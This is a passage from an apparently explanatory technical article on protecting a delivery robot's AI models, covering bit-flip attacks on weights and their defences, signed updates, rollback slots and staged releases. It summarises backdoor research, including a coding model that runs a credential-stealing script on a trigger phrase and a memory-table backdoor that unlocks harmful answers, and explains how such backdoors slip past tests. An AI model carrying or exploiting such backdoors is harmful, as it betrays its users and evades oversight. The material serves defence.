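Sending the robot a new model doesn't remove the weakness. The researchers continued fine-tuning six networks while flipping up to four bits in each round. Four fell to chance accuracy in every run, and the average accuracy of the other two fell below 25 per cent. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the same small tensors stay at high precision.

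Abumandour and colleagues tested two kinds of defence. One, range restriction, limits each layer's outputs to values seen in normal use. It made no difference to the attack's success. Quantized networks already limit their outputs in nearly the same way, and a channel stuck at its limit is still within the permitted range. A stricter version with separate limits for each channel helped one of the six networks, reducing the attack's success rate from 89.8 to 66.5 per cent.

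The other defence runs a smaller model alongside the main one and repeats the computation when the two disagree. It wrongly flagged only 9 per cent of inputs before the researchers attacked both models, and flagged more than 96 per cent afterwards. Repeating the computation could not produce the right answer because it used the same damaged weights, but the increase in flagged inputs is an excellent alarm if the device responds by reloading the weights.

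### Checking weights while the model runs

A more direct defence checks the weights in memory, but checking them all takes time. Several designs save time by checking only what an attacker is expected to change.

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021), designed for 8-bit models, keeps a two-bit signature for each group of weights. The device adds up the weights in a group to get M. One of the two bits is ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2, which is 0 if M contains an even number of whole 128s and 1 if it contains an odd number. If M is 300, it contains two whole 128s, so the bit is 0. If an attacker then flips the top bit of a weight, changing it from 5 to −123, M drops to 172, which contains one whole 128, so the bit becomes 1.

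Two such flips in the same direction leave this bit unchanged, but they change the signature's other bit, which counts 256s. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out in the sum. To make this cancellation harder for an attacker to arrange, RADAR reverses the sign of some weights according to a secret key and spreads each group across the layer. Flips of lower bits often go unnoticed. For example, flipping the second-highest bit changes M by 64, which alters the signature only about half the time.

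In 2021 tests on the image network ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 bit flips. The flips came from an attack that almost always chose the top bit of an 8-bit weight, so the results are weak evidence of how well RADAR would detect a later attack such as CoarseHammer, which doesn't target 8-bit weights. RADAR added less than 1 per cent to the running time in a simulation, and its signatures took up 5.6 KB.

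The method in *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) finds the layers where bit flips do the most damage, hashes them before deployment, and compares those hashes with fresh ones while the model runs. Javaheripi and Koushanfar claim provable limits on how often it misses an attack, with overhead low enough for small devices. It detects changes only in the layers it hashes.

NeuroPots plants decoy weights to attract attackers searching for the most damaging bits, and protects the decoys with checksums. BitShield builds its checks into the program a compiler produces from a model.

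| Design | What it checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | A two-bit signature for each group of 8-bit weights | Many flips of lower bits, and tensors with other number formats |
| HASHTAG | Hashes of the most sensitive layers | The remaining layers |
| NeuroPots | Checksums of decoy weights | Flips by an attacker who ignores the decoys |
| BitShield | Checks inside the compiled program | Models that run in a general framework such as PyTorch |

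Abumandour and colleagues argue that CoarseHammer avoids the first three designs because it doesn't search for the most damaging weights, but they did not test it against any of the four. The argument is convincing for RADAR and NeuroPots, which depend on how the attacker picks bits. It is weaker for HASHTAG, which would detect the attack if its hashes happened to include the biases of an affected layer. BitShield doesn't apply to the many models that aren't compiled into a standalone program.

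### How long a change goes unnoticed

Hashing every weight avoids guessing which ones an attacker will change, but it takes longer. A program that reads a 16 GB model at 2 GB per second needs 8 seconds for a full pass. It reaches a change made at a random moment within 8 seconds, and after 4 seconds on average. In those 4 seconds, a language model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 200 tokens with damaged weights. Reading twice as fast halves the delay but leaves less memory bandwidth for the model.

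A detection delay of a few seconds is acceptable for most accidental damage, which might otherwise last for weeks, but it is too long against an attacker who can take over the host in less than a millisecond. Periodic checks can also miss a change that someone reverses before the next check. Li and colleagues embedded RADAR's checks in the model's own computation because earlier research had shown that attacks could evade periodic checks.

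The device can check some parts of the model more often than others. In the four language models that CoarseHammer attacked, the 8-bit weights hold more than 99.96 per cent of the bits. The attack targets tensors outside those weights, which would total at most 6.4 MB in a 16 GB model with the same proportions. Hashing them at 2 GB per second would take about 3 milliseconds, so the device could do it before every answer and check the rest of the model in the background. Small image networks keep a larger share of their bits at high precision, but a model of a few megabytes is quick to hash in full.

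The check has to read the weights from the memory chips, because the processor's cache of recently used data may hold a good copy while the one in memory is wrong. The expected hashes also need protection from attackers. RADAR, for example, keeps them in memory inside the processor chip.

### Reloading the damaged block

RADAR repairs a model by setting every weight in a damaged group to zero. This recovers most of the lost accuracy because most weights are already close to zero. After ten bit flips had reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.2 per cent, zeroing the affected groups raised it to between 61 and 66 per cent, depending on group size. The paper's abstract gives a figure above 69 per cent, which its results table does not support.

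A device with a good copy of the model in storage can recover fully. If it keeps a hash for each 4 MiB block, a mismatch identifies the damaged block. The device then:

1. stops using the model's answers;
2. reads that block from storage and verifies it against the signed manifest;
3. writes it over the damaged block, and hashes the result in memory;
4. discards any answers and intermediate results since the last successful check;
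5. resumes.

Reading 4 MiB at 2 GB per second takes 2 milliseconds, compared with 8 seconds for the whole model. Step 4 matters for a language model because its KV cache may hold results computed from the damaged weights. If the robot is moving, it should make a controlled stop unless the repair can finish between two camera images.

A block in memory may not match the file byte for byte, because many loaders join or quantize tensors as they load them. The device therefore needs a second set of hashes, which it computes from memory immediately after a verified load. To repair a block, it has to repeat the loader's conversion for that part of the model.

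If a memory cell fails again after a reload, it is probably defective, and the device should stop using that part of memory. After an error they can't correct, NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs replace the affected row with a spare at the next reset. After nine such errors in one bank, or 512 in total, the card reports itself as defective. On the A6000, GPUThor could bring a bank to that limit within 18 hours, so an attacker can use the repair mechanism to put a card out of service.

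Operators can get earlier warning of an attack from the errors that ECC corrects, because the GPU may log thousands of them. Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand, so operators should watch for a sudden rise rather than rely on the total. If the count rises only while one customer's program is running, the operator should move the model to a GPU that nobody else uses.

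## Correctly signed updates that are still harmful

Suppose the publisher retrains the robot's vision model on street photographs from a contractor and signs the result as release 45. The robot finds that the signature is the publisher's, every file matches its hash and the version is newer than its own. But someone planted a few hundred of the photographs, and the new model reports a clear pavement whenever a certain yellow sticker is in view. The robot's checks can't detect this, because the robot has received exactly the files the publisher approved. The Raspberry Pi in Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's tests accepted planted passages for the same reason.

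### Stolen keys, insiders and build systems

An intruder who steals the signing key, or who can use it through the signing server, can sign a model the publisher has never seen. The publisher can catch some of this misuse by comparing the number of signatures in the signing hardware's record with the number of releases it has approved. If the record shows 46 signatures for 45 approved releases, the extra signature needs an explanation. A public log such as Sigstore's allows the same comparison.

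A key can also become unsafe without being stolen. In October 2026, a researcher proved that anyone could calculate eight private keys of eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, from its public certificates. Kudelski Security reports that eMudhra revoked the certificates the next day, but many programs ignore revocation and need a software update. eMudhra used the keys to issue certificates for websites and other services, not models, but an offline robot would also miss such a revocation.

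An employee can also poison the training data and wait for a colleague to sign the model. An honest employee can do the same damage by accepting a poisoned dataset from someone else. Researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo needed as few as 90 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor called MetaBackdoor, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026). The length of the input triggers it, so no word in the input looks suspicious. After substantial retraining on an unrelated task, the attack still succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. A publisher that starts from someone else's model can therefore inherit a backdoor and sign it unknowingly.

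Intruders can also attack the computers that assemble a release. In 2020, the software company SolarWinds signed and distributed a network-management program after intruders had altered it inside the company's build system. The altered program therefore carried a genuine signature, and thousands of customers installed it.

### ProjectDiscovery's backdoored coding model

*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026, describes a test in which the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba. Abliterated models are models that someone has edited so that they no longer refuse requests. People often download these without checking them, but the company points out that any edited model can carry a backdoor.

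The researchers ran the model through Codex CLI, an OpenAI program that lets a language model read files and run commands on a programmer's computer. When a request contained the trigger phrase, the model gave a command to download and run a script that collected the project's passwords and keys. It did this for all 50 test requests with the phrase and gave the correct command for all 50 without it, so a test that didn't include the phrase would have found no errors.

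Fifty requests are too few to show that the model never makes a mistake. If it failed 6 per cent of the time, it would still get 50 out of 50 in about one trial in 20. The score for normal requests also covers only whether the model chose the right command, so it might not reflect a decline in other skills. Neither weakness matters much for the main point, because a backdoor that works nine times in ten would be just as dangerous, and a slightly worse model would probably still pass.

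The model contained only the web address of the harmful script. Whoever controls that address can change the script months later without sending another update. Because the program has to download the script, the operator can stop the attack, even if nobody finds the backdoor, by letting the program connect only to a short list of approved addresses. Blocking known bad sites would not be enough, because the address was on a popular site that many companies trust.

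### BadEngram's changes to a model's memory

Some newer language models have a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that the model looks up using the last few pieces of text. A much smaller set of weights transforms each value and controls how strongly it affects the answer. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion weights. They changed 32.8 million of them, or 0.019 per cent, all in the smaller set.

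The backdoored model was supposed to answer harmful requests when it received the trigger and otherwise refuse them as before. The researchers prepared a separate backdoored model for each of two public collections of harmful requests. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Trigger present | HarmBench, 115 requests | AdvBench, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 1.7% | 0% |
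| Original | Yes | 3.5% | 0% |
| Backdoored | No | 0.9% | 0% |
| Backdoored | Yes | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the backdoored model gave a harmful answer to one HarmBench request and the original model to two, so the backdoored model would have looked slightly safer in an ordinary safety test. A general knowledge test would not have done much to reveal the backdoor either. The model prepared for AdvBench answered 84 of 100 factual questions correctly and the original answered 87, a difference small enough to be chance.

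The trigger still failed on about half of the HarmBench requests. All the requests also included wording meant to get round a model's safeguards, so the figures don't show how the backdoored models respond to plain requests. The evidence that the memory carries the backdoor comes from a model with only 14.2 million weights. In that model, the trigger worked 96.6 per cent of the time, but 0.32 per cent when Fogel and colleagues shut off the memory's effect on the triggered part of the text. They did not repeat this experiment on the large model. These gaps don't undermine their aim of showing that such a backdoor is possible.

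The researchers' own defence is a program that checks the model's files against a signed manifest before loading. It accepted the original Qwen files and rejected the altered ones. Checking the memory table alone would have missed the change. They acknowledge that the program can't detect a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it, so an insider who made the same change before signing would get past it.

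### Conversion after signing

Compressing the signed weights of release 45, compiling them for a particular chip or merging an adapter into them creates a new file that the old signature doesn't cover. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore asks whoever creates such a file to sign it as a new model. Even with a new signature, the publisher's test results apply only to the original.

Converting a model can accidentally change its behaviour. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without changing its performance on tasks, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A quick accuracy test after conversion would not detect the weakened safeguards.

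An attacker can also make a model that becomes harmful only after compression. If compression rounds weights to the nearest 0.01, then 0.026 and 0.034 both become 0.03. Many full-precision models therefore become the same compressed model, and one of them may behave well even if the compressed version doesn't. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) demonstrated this with language models that seemed normal at full precision. After compression with common methods, the models wrote insecure code, inserted content chosen by the attacker or refused harmless requests.

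Adapting a model to a new task can have a similar effect. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor in image models that needs both a trigger and a particular lightweight method of customisation. In one test, the trigger worked 0.10 per cent of the time before customisation, the same as in a clean model, and close to 99 per cent of the time afterwards. Two of the six published defences tested against BadBone rated every poisoned model as clean. However, the attacker has to predict roughly what the model's next user will do with it.

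The publisher should therefore test and sign the version that the robot will actually run, after every conversion. A fleet with two kinds of chip needs two files and two rounds of tests. Some robots compile the model themselves when they first start it. For these, the publisher can run the same conversion on the same hardware, test the result and put its hash in the manifest, so that the robot can compare it with the hash of its own compiled version. The signed original is still worth keeping so that others can repeat the conversion.

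### Records of how a publisher built a model

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that publishers sign provenance claims as well as the list of hashes. These claims describe the process and inputs that produced the model. The record for release 45 might list the training program's version, the hash of the photograph collection, and release 44 as the starting point. A publisher can sign a test score in the same way.

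In-toto, whose statement format OMS uses, also defines how to link records of separate steps. The publisher first signs a plan that names the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step then signs the hashes of its input and output files. If the conversion step starts from different weights than training produced, the hashes won't match, which reveals the swap.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) grades how far users can trust such records. Its first build level only requires that a record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record, so a developer can't write it by hand. The third also requires the service to keep its signing key away from the programs it runs, which prevents a malicious training script from forging its own record.

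An intruder who controls the build service can still produce a false record, and even a truthful record can describe a harmful model. The record for release 45 would correctly list the contractor's photographs, but it wouldn't show that someone had planted some of them. Records are more useful once somebody discovers the problem, because the publisher can then use them to find every other model it trained on the same photographs.

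### Why retraining rarely reproduces the same weights

With ordinary software, a second party can check a build by compiling the same source code with the same tools and comparing hashes. If the hashes match, an intruder would have had to compromise both computers to tamper with the build. Many software projects now support this check, but it seldom works for a trained model.

Training the same model twice can produce different weights, partly because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it starts with 1.00 and adds 0.004 twice, it rounds back to 1.00 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel and may combine them in a different order on each run. Each small difference affects the next training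 step, and after many thousands of steps most of the weights may differ. A different number of GPUs, another version of a library or a new random order of the training photographs also changes the result.

The publisher can force a fixed order, which usually slows training somewhat. Training a small vision model on identical hardware and software might then produce the same model every time. For a very large language model, the second party would also have to pay for another full training run.

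If the weights don't match, the second party has to decide whether tampering caused the differences. BadEngram changed 0.019 per cent of a model's weights, which would be easy to miss among the differences between two legitimate training runs. Comparing test scores doesn't solve the problem, because a backdoor may leave them almost unchanged. Even a perfect match would show only that nobody tampered with the model during the build, because if both parties train on the planted photographs, both models will have the backdoor.

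Conversion is much easier to reproduce than training, as Liu and Tsai found once they had the right settings. A publisher that records these settings can ask someone else to repeat the conversion and compare hashes, which would reveal whether an intruder had altered the weights during that step.

### Several independent approvals

If the robots require signatures from three people, as TUF allows, no single employee can approve a harmful release. However, this offers less protection if all three rely on the same evidence.

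If three approvers each have a 60 per cent chance of noticing that a release is harmful, and they investigate independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. If they all rely on the same report, the chance stays at 60 per cent. If an intruder controls the build system that produced the report, the chance may be close to zero.

One approver could investigate where the new training data came from, a second could repeat the conversion, and a third could test the model on a computer outside the build system. Each should compute the manifest's hash on their own machine before signing, because a compromised server could show them one release and have them sign another. These checks take time, and an urgent repair may have to wait until enough approvers are available.

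### Comparison with the previous release

Microsoft researchers used a technique called Lazarus to plant a backdoor in a language model by altering fewer than ten neurons that were normally almost inactive, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Advanced AI agents could spot the unusual weights when asked, but reliable detection required comparison with the original weights. Microsoft advises organisations to compare each model with its declared base before deployment and after every update.

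Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas an edit like Lazarus makes large changes to a few. An engineer can look for this by computing

d = ‖w_new − w_old‖ / ‖w_old‖

for each row w of a weight matrix, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If 4,095 rows have changed by less than 1 per cent and one has changed by 80 per cent, that row needs an explanation.

Comparing release 45 with release 44 is most useful when the publisher planned a small update. If only the last layer was supposed to change, a change anywhere else is enough reason to stop the update. Retraining for winter streets may alter every layer, and a backdoor that the model learned from planted photographs might not stand out among those changes. The comparison also would not find a backdoor that was already in release 44.

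The Model Provenance Kit, a broader tool from the network-equipment company Cisco, estimates whether two models have a common origin. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports that the tool classified 107 of 111 pairs correctly and recognised all the standard compressed copies. Its four errors involved extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers. The tool can expose a false label on a downloaded model, but it is unlikely to expose a backdoor like BadEngram, because a model with so few changed weights would still look closely related to the original.

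### Tests by a second party

If outside testers choose their own street scenes, an insider can't prepare the model for the test. A public log also helps, because the testers can confirm that the hash of the model they tested matches that of the model the publisher released. But the testers don't know the trigger. If it appears in one scene in a million, a test with 20,000 random scenes has a 2 per cent chance of including it. The testers could add stickers to some scenes, but only if they suspected that a sticker might be the trigger.

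*Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that searches for triggers automatically. It relies on the tendency of backdoored language models to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner extracts memorised text, then looks for phrases that draw an unusual share of the model's attention and make its output more predictable. It doesn't always need to find the exact trigger, because an approximate version may also activate the backdoor.

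ProjectDiscovery probably underrates specialised tools when it claims that "almost nothing you run today would notice" a backdoor like the one in its test, though the claim may be true of the checks most companies use. Microsoft's scanner works best when a trigger always leads to the same output, which describes ProjectDiscovery's backdoor well.

Other triggers would be harder to find. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports planting the same backdoor in five models, with a trigger based on the meaning of a request instead of a fixed phrase, so searching for a suspicious phrase would not find it. Such a search would also miss MetaBackdoor's trigger, although a test with long enough conversations might activate it by chance. Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner can't detect every kind of backdoor.

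Since some backdoors will escape detection, the operator also has to limit what a harmful model can do. For AI agents, Microsoft recommends minimal permissions, isolated execution of generated code and human approval of risky commands. The publisher of a robot's model can send a new release to a few robots first, though a backdoor may stay inactive throughout the trial.

### Provenance before behaviour?

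In October 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA. The paper advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", as quoted by Help Net Security. A company should first use a signature to confirm that it has the file the publisher released, and only then test what the model does. If there is no signature, it should record the model's integrity as an open risk. According to the paper, testing can establish only how a file behaves, not what it is.

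This order makes sense because a test result applies only to the file that was tested. A company that tests a model without recording its hash can't tell whether it later deploys the same model. Checking a signature is also quick, and it rejects models altered after release, including the altered Qwen files in the BadEngram tests.

The objection is that provenance moves the user's trust to the signer without establishing that the model is safe. The Coalition for Secure AI concedes that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It expects users to stop trusting a publisher that makes a false claim, but by then a robot running the model may have hit someone. The signer may also know little about the model's early history. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* notes that some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models are based on Alibaba's Qwen weights and others on Meta's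 Llama weights. NVIDIA can vouch for its own work on these models, but has to rely on Alibaba and Meta to vouch for the original weights.

The objection is right about what a signature proves, but that is not a reason to test first. Microsoft and NVIDIA don't treat provenance as a substitute for testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that in December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing and reducing risky behaviour that it developed with Microsoft and other partners.

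Provenance checks help some users more than others. They prevent many of the easiest attacks on a company that downloads models from strangers. But the delivery robot already accepts models from only one publisher, and another signature check would not protect it against the planted photographs. Its publisher would gain more from investigating the contractor's data and fitting a simple distance sensor that stops the robot even when the model detects no obstacle.

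## Switching to the new model, testing it and going back

Some faults will get past every check a publisher makes before release, so the robot needs a way to try a new model and return to the old one. If the robot overwrites release 42 with release 43 and the new release fails to start, the robot has no working model and a technician has to fetch it.

### Two storage slots

A safer robot has two storage slots, A and B, each large enough for a complete release. While release 42 runs from slot A, the robot:

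1. writes release 43 to slot B, leaving slot A alone;
2. reads slot B back and checks its signature, hashes and version;
3. changes a small record, called the pointer, to name slot B as the one to start from, on trial;
4. restarts and tests release 43;
5. confirms release 43, or changes the pointer back to slot A.

The device activates the new model at step 4. Many Android phones update their operating system in much the same way. *A/B (seamless) system updates*, from the Android Open Source Project, describes the unused slot as a fallback that the phone can return to if something goes wrong during the update or just after it. For this to work, the update must not change any storage that the running slot uses, and the project applies this rule even to storage that has only one copy.

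The rule about single copies is easy to break. Suppose the robot stores its camera's height in metres in a calibration file outside both slots. Release 43 works in centimetres, so it changes 0.6 to 60 when it first starts. If the trial then fails, release 42 reads the changed file and treats the camera as being 60 metres above the pavement. Each slot should therefore have its own copy of any file that a release may rewrite.

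The pointer has to change in a single step, but the power can fail halfway through writing even a small record. The robot therefore keeps two copies of the pointer, each with a sequence number and a checksum, and overwrites the older one at each update. At every start, it uses the copy with the higher sequence number, or the other copy if that one's checksum is wrong. The pointer also records whether the release is on trial or confirmed.

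| Power fails while the robot is | State of the storage | What happens at the next start |
|---|---|---|
| Writing slot B | Slot B is incomplete. | Release 42 starts, and the robot resumes writing. |
| Checking slot B | Slot B is complete but unchecked. | Release 42 starts, and the robot repeats the check. |
| Changing the pointer | The new copy of the pointer is damaged. | Release 42 starts, because the other copy names slot A. |
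| Testing release 43 | The pointer names slot B, on trial. | Release 43 starts again, with one try fewer. |
| Confirming release 43 | The new copy of the pointer is damaged. | The trial continues, because the other copy still says "on trial". |
| Returning to slot A | The new copy of the pointer is damaged. | Release 43 gets another try if any remain. Otherwise release 42 starts. |

The robot has to limit how many times it tries a new release, or it would restart forever if the release crashed during start-up. U-Boot, an open-source bootloader, counts the tries. According to a comment in a copy of its code on the code-hosting site Tangled, U-Boot chooses the slot with the higher priority, provided that the slot has started successfully before or has tries left. Each start of an unproven slot uses up one try. With three tries, a robot whose new release crashes every time is back on release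 42 at the fourth start. To recover from a release that freezes without crashing, the robot also needs a hardware timer that restarts it unless the software keeps resetting the timer.

The bootloader can't test whether a release works, because it hands over control before the release runs. Under the Android Open Source Project's rules, the bootloader must never mark a slot as successful; the operating system does this. The robot should wait even longer before marking the slot as successful, because a model with a missing layer or the wrong weights can start normally.

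Two slots also need twice the storage, which is trivial for the robot but means a second terabyte of disk for the largest language models. They don't prevent several computers from switching at different times. If the camera module starts its half of release 43 while the main computer is still running release 42, the robot confuses metres with centimetres. Both computers should finish checking their new slots before either changes its pointer, and the robot should stay parked until both report the same release number.

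### Keeping release 42 without allowing a rollback

Fallback conflicts with the protection against rollback attacks. A fallback and a rollback attack both take the robot from release 43 to release 42, so a simple comparison of version numbers would block both.

The robot can resolve this by keeping two version numbers. The first is the highest version it has found in a valid manifest, which still limits what it may download. The second is the lowest version it may start. The robot keeps this number in a hardware counter and raises it only after it has confirmed the new release.

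| Moment | Slot A | Slot B | Oldest acceptable download | Lowest version it may start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 42, running | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Release 43 written and checked | 42, running | 43 | 43 | 42 |
| Trial | 42 | 43, running | 43 | 42 |
| Trial succeeds | 42 | 43, running | 43 | 43 |
| Trial fails instead | 42, running | 43, marked as failed | 43 | 42 |

If the robot raised the counter for the lowest allowed version to 43 before the trial and release 43 then failed to start, it would have no release it was allowed to run, and it couldn't lower the counter again. If it never raised the counter, someone with access to its storage could change the pointer months later and bring back the fault with parked bicycles. If the power fails after the robot confirms release 43 but before it raises the counter, it corrects the counter at its next start.

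The exception lets the robot return only to the copy of release 42 already in slot A. The robot won't accept release 42 from the network, and it can never start release 41. It also has to record that release 43 failed, or it will install that release again the next night.

An attacker can still abuse the trial by cutting the robot's power at every start, which uses up the tries and keeps the robot on release 42. A failed trial should therefore raise an alarm with the operator as well as being logged. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in release 42, the publisher may want the robot to immediately raise the lowest version it accepts. This removes the fallback, so the publisher should do it only if the robot has a separate minimal model that can bring it to a safe stop.

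Once the robot has confirmed release 43, it can no longer use its copy of release 42. It should then copy release 43 into slot A, so that a damaged disk block in slot B doesn't leave it without a model. If a fault in release 43 appears later, the publisher has to reissue the files from release 42 as release 44. A longer trial keeps release 42 usable for longer, but it also gives an attacker more time to force the robot back to that release.

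### Test inputs with known outputs

Before release 43 controls the wheels, the robot can run it on stored images for which the publisher has recorded the model's scores. If the robot's scores differ, something has gone wrong between the publisher's computer and the robot's chip. These known-answer tests find many faults that don't stop the model from running, such as a layer without weights or a scale that the loader ignored.

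The stored images have to go through the same processing as images from the camera. If they bypass the new preprocessing code, the test won't reveal an error there, such as swapped red and blue channels. The robot should compare scores as well as labels, because a fault can lower the score for a kerb from 0.94 to 0.71 without changing the label.

Even a sound robot rarely gets exactly the publisher's scores, because different chips add and round in different orders. The test therefore needs a tolerance t, and accepts a score s if it is close enough to the recorded score r:

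|s − r| ≤ t.

The publisher can find a suitable tolerance by running the images on robots known to be sound. If the largest difference on any of them is 0.004, a tolerance of 0.01 leaves some margin. If the tolerance is so tight that a sound robot exceeds it on one image in 100,000, a test with 300 images wrongly rejects 0.3 per cent of robots, or 30 in a fleet of 10,000. A tolerance that is too loose lets real faults through.

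A robot's scores can be checked without a tolerance if the publisher's test robot has the same chip and runs the same software in a fixed order. The scores should then match to the last bit, and any difference needs to be explained. Models that compute with 8-bit whole numbers also come closer to exact agreement, because the sum of whole numbers doesn't depend on the order of addition.

For language models, it is better to give the model a fixed text and compare its scores for each next token than to compare the answers it writes. A tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

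The number of test inputs determines how rare a fault the test can find. The calculation is the same as for a random sample of weights. If a fault shows on 1 per cent of inputs, 300 independent tests have about a 95 per cent chance of finding it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and they take 15 seconds at 50 milliseconds per image. In general, a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that shows on a fraction p of inputs requires about 3/p tests. A fault that shows on one input in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 images, which take 25 minutes.

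The test inputs need to be independent, and 300 consecutive frames from one street are not, because they are nearly the same picture. If the images come from only ten scenes and a fault affects whole scenes, the test is closer to one with ten independent inputs than one with 300, and the chance of finding a 1 per cent fault drops to about 10 per cent.

A backdoor is much harder to detect, because 300 scenes are very unlikely to include a trigger as rare as the yellow sticker. If the set of images is fixed, repeating the test doesn't improve the odds. A known-answer test can miss the backdoor even if its images include the sticker, because the publisher records the expected scores by running the same model, and a backdoored model's scores will match them. Only images that people have labelled can show that the model itself is wrong.

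### Shadow running

Stored images can't cover everything a robot meets outdoors, so shadow running tests the new model on live camera images while the old model stays in control. The robot records the new model's answers but doesn't act on them.

The robot needs enough computing power to run both models. If the camera delivers an image every 100 milliseconds, and release 42 takes 40 milliseconds to process it and release 43 takes 45, the robot can run both on every image. On a slower chip, the new model might process only every tenth image, and the test would then miss faults that depend on a rapid sequence. Release 43 also reports distances in centimetres, unlike release 42, so the robot has to convert one model's distances before comparing them.

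The models can disagree because the new one has improved. Release 43, for example, is supposed to detect parked bicycles that release 42 misses. Somebody therefore has to look at a sample of the disagreements and decide which model was right. This review doesn't catch mistakes that both models make, because they don't produce a disagreement.

The main limitation is that the new model doesn't control the robot, so the log can't show what its decisions would have led to. If release 43 would have swerved around a shadow on the ground, the log records a detected obstacle but not that the robot would then have hit a lamp post. Replaying the situation in a simulator can show some of these consequences. The others can be observed only when the new model drives, preferably on a few robots.

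### Staged release and stopping rules

In a staged release, the publisher sends the update to a small group first and to larger groups later. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, the release might start with 50 and reach 500 on day two, 3,000 on day four and the whole fleet on day seven.

The publisher should decide in advance what will stop the release, because people under pressure to ship find it easy to explain away a few bad reports. Suppose each robot on release 42 makes an average of 0.02 emergency stops a day, so fifty robots make about two over two days. The publisher could decide to stop release 43 if fifty robots running it make seven or more in the same time. If the stops are independent and release 43 is no worse than release 42, the probability of reaching that limit by chance is less than 1 in 200.

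Testing on such a small group reveals only large problems. If release 43 triples the rate of emergency stops, the expected number in the first group is six, and the rule halts the release only about 39 per cent of the time. The 500 robots in the second stage would make about 60 stops in two days instead of 20, and the publisher would almost certainly notice. No stage of this length would reveal a fault that causes one collision in a million robot-days.

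The rule also has to count robots that stop reporting. A robot that can't start sends no error reports, so a dashboard that counts only errors may show very few when a release has stopped many robots from starting. The first group should include every type of chip, and robots in cold cities as well as those near the publisher's office.

Delay is also dangerous when the update repairs a serious fault. On the schedule above, the robots wait a total of about 60,000 robot-days for release 43. If the bicycle fault causes one collision in 50,000 robot-days, about 1.2 collisions can be expected during the wait. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that release 43 contains a serious new fault, which would cause one collision in 500 robot-days and take a day to withdraw. If all 10,000 robots received the release at once, that fault would cause 20 collisions, so the expected number is 2 per cent of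 20, or 0.4. On these figures, the publisher should release it to all of them immediately. If the bicycle fault were ten times rarer, only 0.12 collisions would be expected during the wait, and the staged release would be better.

Publishers seldom know these probabilities well, and the 2 per cent is the hardest to estimate. They do have options between the two extremes, such as shortening each stage to a few hours or having every robot still on release 42 drive slowly near bicycles until it is updated.

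### Tesla's October 2021 release

A fault can depend on what a vehicle was doing before the model started running, as Tesla found in 2021. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes what happened almost hour by hour.

Late on Saturday 23 October, Tesla sent release 2021.36.5.2 to cars in a limited early-access group for its driver-assistance software. The release broke communication between two onboard chips when a car woke from one of two standby modes in which one of the chips sleeps. The neural networks that process video on that chip could then run less consistently. With other vehicles nearby, this could produce negative velocities for detected objects, which could trigger false collision warnings and automatic emergency braking.

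Customers began reporting these events on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it switched off the warnings and automatic braking, returned the software to the nearest available version, or did both. By evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault and had written a fix. They tested release 2021.36.5.3 overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. When Tesla filed the report on 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the fix. Unexpected braking can cause a rear-end collision, but the company knew of no crashes or injuries.

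Nothing in this account suggests a damaged file or a wrong weight, so hashes and signatures would not have caught the problem. A known-answer test straight after installation might well have passed too, because the car had not yet entered sleep mode. Still images would have been a poor test anyway, because velocity is calculated from several images and depends on when each result arrives.

Tesla could probably have caught the fault by putting a car to sleep, waking it, replaying a recorded drive with other vehicles in view, and checking both the velocities and their timing. Its engineers could reproduce the fault within a day, so they were able to run such a test once they knew what to look for. A delivery robot can check for similar faults by repeating its stored tests after every wake and including at least one sleep in the trial before it confirms a release.

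Limiting the release to the early-access group kept the fault away from most of Tesla's cars. Given how quickly complaints arrived, a first stage of a few hundred cars might have exposed far fewer people to it. The recall report describes the corrected software but does not describe any change to Tesla's tests or the size of its first release group.

### CrowdStrike's July 2024 content update

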